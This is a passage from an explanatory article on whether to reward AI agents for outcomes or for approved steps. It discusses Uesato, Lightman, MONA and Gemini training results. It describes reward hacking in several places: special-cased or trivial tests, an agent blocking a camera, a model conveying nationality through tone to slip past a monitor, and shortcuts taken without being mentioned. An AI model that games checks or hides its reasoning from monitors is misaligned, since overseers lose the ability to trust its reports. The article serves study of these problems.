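However, the definition applies equally to final checks. A test suite is a proxy for working software, and the boat was maximising the game's own score. If strong optimisation exploits proxies, it will exploit these too. The premises therefore support a weaker conclusion, that designers should reward whichever proxy is hardest to exploit, which is often but not always a measure of the result.

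David Silver and Richard Sutton recently renewed the case for rewarding results in their essay *The Era of Experience*. They propose that AI agents learn from measurable effects on the world, such as profit, exam results and energy consumption. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to the essay, disputes their plan for keeping such agents aligned with human wishes. These quantities are easy to measure, but an agent could improve them in ways nobody wants. For example, a tutor could improve exam results by leaking the questions.

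The textbook advice is about what to reward, not when to reward it. A designer who follows it can reward the vacuum cleaner for a clean floor at every moment instead of waiting until the end of an episode.

### The argument for rewarding steps

The opposing argument assigns the scoring to an *overseer*, which can be a person, a program or a group of both:

1. A check on the final state passes every route that leads to an acceptable state.
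2. Some routes are unacceptable, and some of these leave no trace at the end.
3. An overseer can judge a step before seeing how it turns out.
4. Designers should therefore reward the steps that the overseer approves.

An agent can pass a final check by an unacceptable route, as when a coding agent rewrites its tests or a robot cracks a contact while inserting a part. A designer can widen the check to cover the route without giving a reward at every step. A driving examiner, for example, watches the whole trip and gives one mark at the end, which can take every near miss into account. The main drawback of a single mark is slower learning. Jia and colleagues showed that the slowdown can be modest, and Chen and colleagues showed that it can be exponential.

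Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give another reason to reward steps. Suppose an assistant is rewarded for the total satisfaction a user reports over many conversations. It can raise that total by gradually steering the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If each action is instead judged and rewarded on its own, a later change in the user's preferences doesn't increase the reward for that action. The assistant might still influence the user, but training no longer reinforces the influence.

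The weakest assumption behind rewarding steps is that an overseer can judge them before seeing the result. Go experts misjudged one of AlphaGo's moves, and even a small error rate matters over a long task. A judge that wrongly rejects 5% of good steps will reject at least one step in about 40% of flawless ten-step solutions, if its errors are independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A series of steps can also do damage even when each one looks harmless.

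A learner can also exploit flaws in a judge of steps, as *VeriGate* warns. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that replacing a program that checks answers with a network that judges steps brings back the weakness that checkable answers had removed. Neither argument settles the question in general, because each assumes that the evaluation it favours is harder to exploit.

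### What an overseer cannot see

In 2014 the AI researcher Daniel Dewey proposed the *reward engineering principle*, which holds that as reinforcement learning systems become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that produce the desired behaviour becomes both more important and more difficult. A chess program can do little except play legal moves, so rewarding wins is enough. An agent that can use a computer has far more ways to earn its reward, and people watch less of what it does.

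Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later stated this problem more precisely. An agent A attempts a task, and an evaluation of the full record gives it a reward between 0 and 1. The designer can consult an overseer H, which is more capable than A and makes good decisions. The problem is to find an evaluation under which A's best strategy is also to make good decisions. Christiano considered three approaches, none of which fully works even with help from H.

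In *direct supervision*, an overseer H scores what an agent A does. Suppose A's task is to draw an original picture, and it instead copies an existing one with small changes. A needs to look at only one picture to do this, but H might have to compare the result with every existing picture to detect the copying. Although H is more capable in general, A knows more about how it made this picture.

In *imitation learning*, H demonstrates the task and A learns to behave similarly. Suppose H builds a tower of blocks quickly, and 99% of its towers stay up. A is clumsier, so its towers always fall when it works at that speed. A should work slowly, but H never demonstrates that. Imitation learning also has the problem with copied pictures, because a common way to train an imitator uses a second network to distinguish the imitator's work from H's, and that network would have to recognise a copy.

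In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the algorithm infers a reward that H appears to be maximising, then trains A on it. If H always builds perfect towers, its behaviour doesn't show how much height A should give up for stability. The inferred reward also has to score A's actions, so it misses the same things as an overseer who scores them directly.

One remedy is to show H how A chose its action. This is easy if A keeps a record of the pictures it looked at, but not if A memorised a picture during training and reproduces it from its parameters. Designers could train A to explain its work, but an honest explanation will sometimes lower its score. In those cases, training for high scores conflicts with training for useful explanations.

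Real overseers also aren't always more capable than the systems they judge. Uesato and colleagues conclude that step-based methods will remain competitive only if people's understanding improves, through training or with help from experts or other AI systems.

### Marking mathematics line by line

Researchers first compared the two kinds of feedback carefully on language models in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school word problems. They measured how often its final answer was wrong and how often it reached a correct answer with at least one wrong step. One solution correctly concluded that a man used 12 face masks in two days, but included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

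The most outcome-based method gave the model five worked examples and then reinforced solutions that reached the right answer. The most process-based method trained it to imitate solutions written by people. Some versions also used a *judge*, a network that helped choose among 96 attempts at each problem. The team trained one judge only on final answers and another on 9,856 step labels based on where people had marked the first major mistake.

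| Training | Choice among attempts | Wrong answers | Correct answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for final answers | most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for final answers | judge trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | judge trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | judge trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

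Rewarding final answers produced nearly as many correct answers as imitation and needed only a few tokens of human-written material per problem instead of hundreds. But it left many more errors in the reasoning. The figures for flawed reasoning are rough. The 19.8%, for example, would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both human raters found it, and 31.7% if either rater finding it was enough.

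The judge trained only on final answers also learned to assess the reasoning. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on just 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a network than working out the answer. When they used this judge's scores to train the model that had started from five examples, flawed reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this improvement may be specific to mathematics, where wrong reasoning rarely leads to the right answer. When users rate the output, flattering them can be an effective way to get a high score.

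*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment at OpenAI with harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The team mostly showed them wrong solutions that its current judge had rated highly, because these revealed the judge's mistakes. A judge trained on the labels then estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the product of these estimates was the solution's score. If nine steps each get 0.98 and one gets 0.1, the solution scores about 0.08.

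When a judge trained on steps scored many attempts at each of 500 test problems, the highest-scoring attempt was correct for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the same method was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a judge trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

The two judges had learned from different solutions, which could partly explain these results. The team therefore trained smaller judges on identical solutions, using the large judge in place of human markers. Step labels still worked best at every amount of data. A small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues saw little difference in final answers.

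Lightman and colleagues said their method had a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, though they didn't know whether this would hold outside mathematics. They used the judge to choose among more than a thousand solutions, but never to train the model that wrote them. Even this selection may favor a solution that fools the judge. Reinforcement learning makes the risk much greater because it teaches the model to write such solutions more often. The experiment is good evidence that step labels produce better judges, but it doesn't show that those judges are safe to use as rewards.

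### Step scores without human markers

Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so later researchers automated it. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM estimate a step's quality by having a model complete the solution from that point many times. GenPRM generates written reasoning before classifying a step as correct or incorrect, so its feedback also identifies the error.

Trained judges have had trouble with unfamiliar material. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that they typically fail on harder problems than those in the two standard collections, and do worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step. An agent's steps are harder to judge. A line of algebra is right or wrong, but *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that whether an agent's action was correct is often unclear and has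 to be estimated from the eventual result.

A step score estimated this way predicts the outcome. If a coding agent's continuations often pass by special-casing the tests, a step that prepares for special-casing will get a high score. Scoring every step speeds up learning, but it makes the agent's method acceptable only if the scores depend on something other than the same final check.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* offers a different solution for tasks that a designer can divide into standard operations. A program checks whether each operation's inputs and outputs have the declared form. This check is hard to fool and needs no human labels, but it can't determine whether the operation was a sensible choice.

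### MONA: stopping later results from rewarding earlier steps

Ordinary reinforcement learning can undermine even step rewards that don't depend on results. When a later step earns a high reward, training also reinforces the earlier steps that made it possible. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed this connection in a method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two methods choose an action to maximise different quantities:

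ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps

MONA: reward for this step + the overseer's approval

Here "approval" is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens next. The training is *myopic*, or short-sighted, because later events cannot reinforce the action. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can recognize the value of each step in advance.

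Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It gets a reward of 0.9 for the tests if they are valid and correct, whether they are thorough or trivially easy. It then gets a reward equal to the share of the tests its program passes, which is 0.6 if the tests are thorough and 1.0 if they are easy.

| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
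| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests because they raise the total reward. Under MONA, the program's reward affects only how the agent learns to write programs, so training doesn't favour easy tests. But MONA can't correct a bad reward for the tests. If easy tests contained fewer mistakes and scored 1.0, training under MONA would also favour them.

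Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model. With ordinary training, it learned to write simple tests and poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. Both methods used the same rewards, so the improvement came from how training used them.

In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The team built the data so that deciding by nationality was always "correct", while deciding by cash flow was correct 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model stopped mentioning nationality but still conveyed it through tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English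 applicant than for a Welsh one. Swapping the nationalities made its decisions much less accurate, which confirmed that it was still using nationality. With MONA, swapping them had little effect, and the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

In one run, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still conveyed nationality through tone. The penalty therefore didn't cause the concealment, which probably came from an existing reluctance to mention nationality.

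The last test was a simple grid world in which an agent had to push a block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. Each block earned 1, and each move cost 0.01. The intended solution returns 0.90 if it takes 10 moves. An agent that first obstructs the camera can push in two blocks, which would return 1.70 if it took 30 moves. Agents trained to look far enough ahead learned to do this, while agents trained with MONA did not. Even when the team added a lot of random error to the overseer's approval, agents trained to look a suitable number of steps ahead could do the task without cheating.

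### Approval that depends on results

The protection fails if approval depends on observed outcomes. In a variation of the loan experiment, the team approved each rewritten application according to how well a fixed copy of the model then decided the case. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, this time to the fixed copy. Step scores obtained by running attempts to the end, as in Math-Shepherd, may have the same problem.

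Farquhar and colleagues describe how the same thing could happen with human forecasters. If traders in a prediction market bet on how well each application will do, some may notice the hidden clue and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the application without knowing why the traders favoured it.

MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming experiment, the agent could still special-case its tests. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate and too small to do unacceptable harm by itself. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current step.

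MONA excludes good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, so an agent trained this way would be unlikely to discover a move like AlphaGo's. Designers can recover some performance by letting training look a few steps ahead, but this also allows more elaborate cheating. For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues recommended in 2025 that developers rely on better monitoring for the time being and consider MONA for much more capable systems. Since then, METR and others have found agents cheating in longer and more elaborate ways. MONA's language-model experiments had only two steps, so they don't show whether an overseer could give useful approval throughout a day-long software project.

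### Penalising what a model writes

A language model often states in its written reasoning that it is about to take a shortcut. This makes the reasoning seem useful for judging the model's steps, but penalizing shortcuts there can make them harder to detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied such a penalty. The model discussed shortcuts much less, but it took more of them without saying so.

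*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). By the end of training, words associated with reward hacking appeared 61% less often, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions were 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied on the model's admissions could therefore have caught at most 89% of shortcuts at the start of training and 64% at the end.

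If the model also took 26% more shortcuts, the number it left unmentioned rose about fourfold (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2), while the number it mentioned fell by only about 10%. The 61% drop would then mostly reflect the model writing less about shortcuts rather than mentioning fewer of them.

In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The affected run was small and not part of any released model, so the exact figures may not apply to larger runs. Google cites the result to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

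The result shows the conflict Christiano described between earning a high score and giving the overseer useful information. It is stronger evidence against penalizing a model for mentioning a shortcut than against rewarding correct steps in mathematics. A model can avoid the penalty by changing its description while still taking the shortcut. Lightman and colleagues' markers judged whether each line of mathematics was correct, and a wrong line remains wrong however the model describes it. Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned that written reasoning may not match the computation inside the network.

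Avoiding such penalties doesn't guarantee honest reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments in which open models were trained with a general penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty didn't target discussion of cheating, yet the models learned to cheat while their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem.

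### Where each approach works better

Rewarding results works best when a reliable check covers everything that matters and the learner can't interfere with the check. A computer-checked proof comes close, because the checker rejects any proof with a bad step, though people still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant. Rewarding results also has an advantage when the result is much easier to measure than the method is to judge. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chips, where a program can measure a layout's area and power use, but judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge.

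Step rewards are more useful when people care about the steps themselves. A student needs a correct explanation as well as a correct answer, and someone who asks a factual question may need to see the sources. Step rewards also help when the learner can influence the final check, as long as later results don't reinforce the earlier steps. For example, if an agent writes its own tests, a designer could reward the tests based on an overseer's judgement and use the test results to reward only the program.

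How much harm a mistake can do also matters. A self-driving car can learn from crashes in a simulator, but on a public road a reward given at the end of the trip comes too late to prevent a crash. The designer therefore has to restrict some actions beforehand, even if this rules out a few good strategies.

The choice is harder when people can judge neither the steps nor the result. In a long research project, experts may disagree about which experiment is worth running, and they may not know for years whether the conclusion was right. More frequent rewards would give the learner more feedback, but nobody would know whether that feedback was teaching it to do good research.
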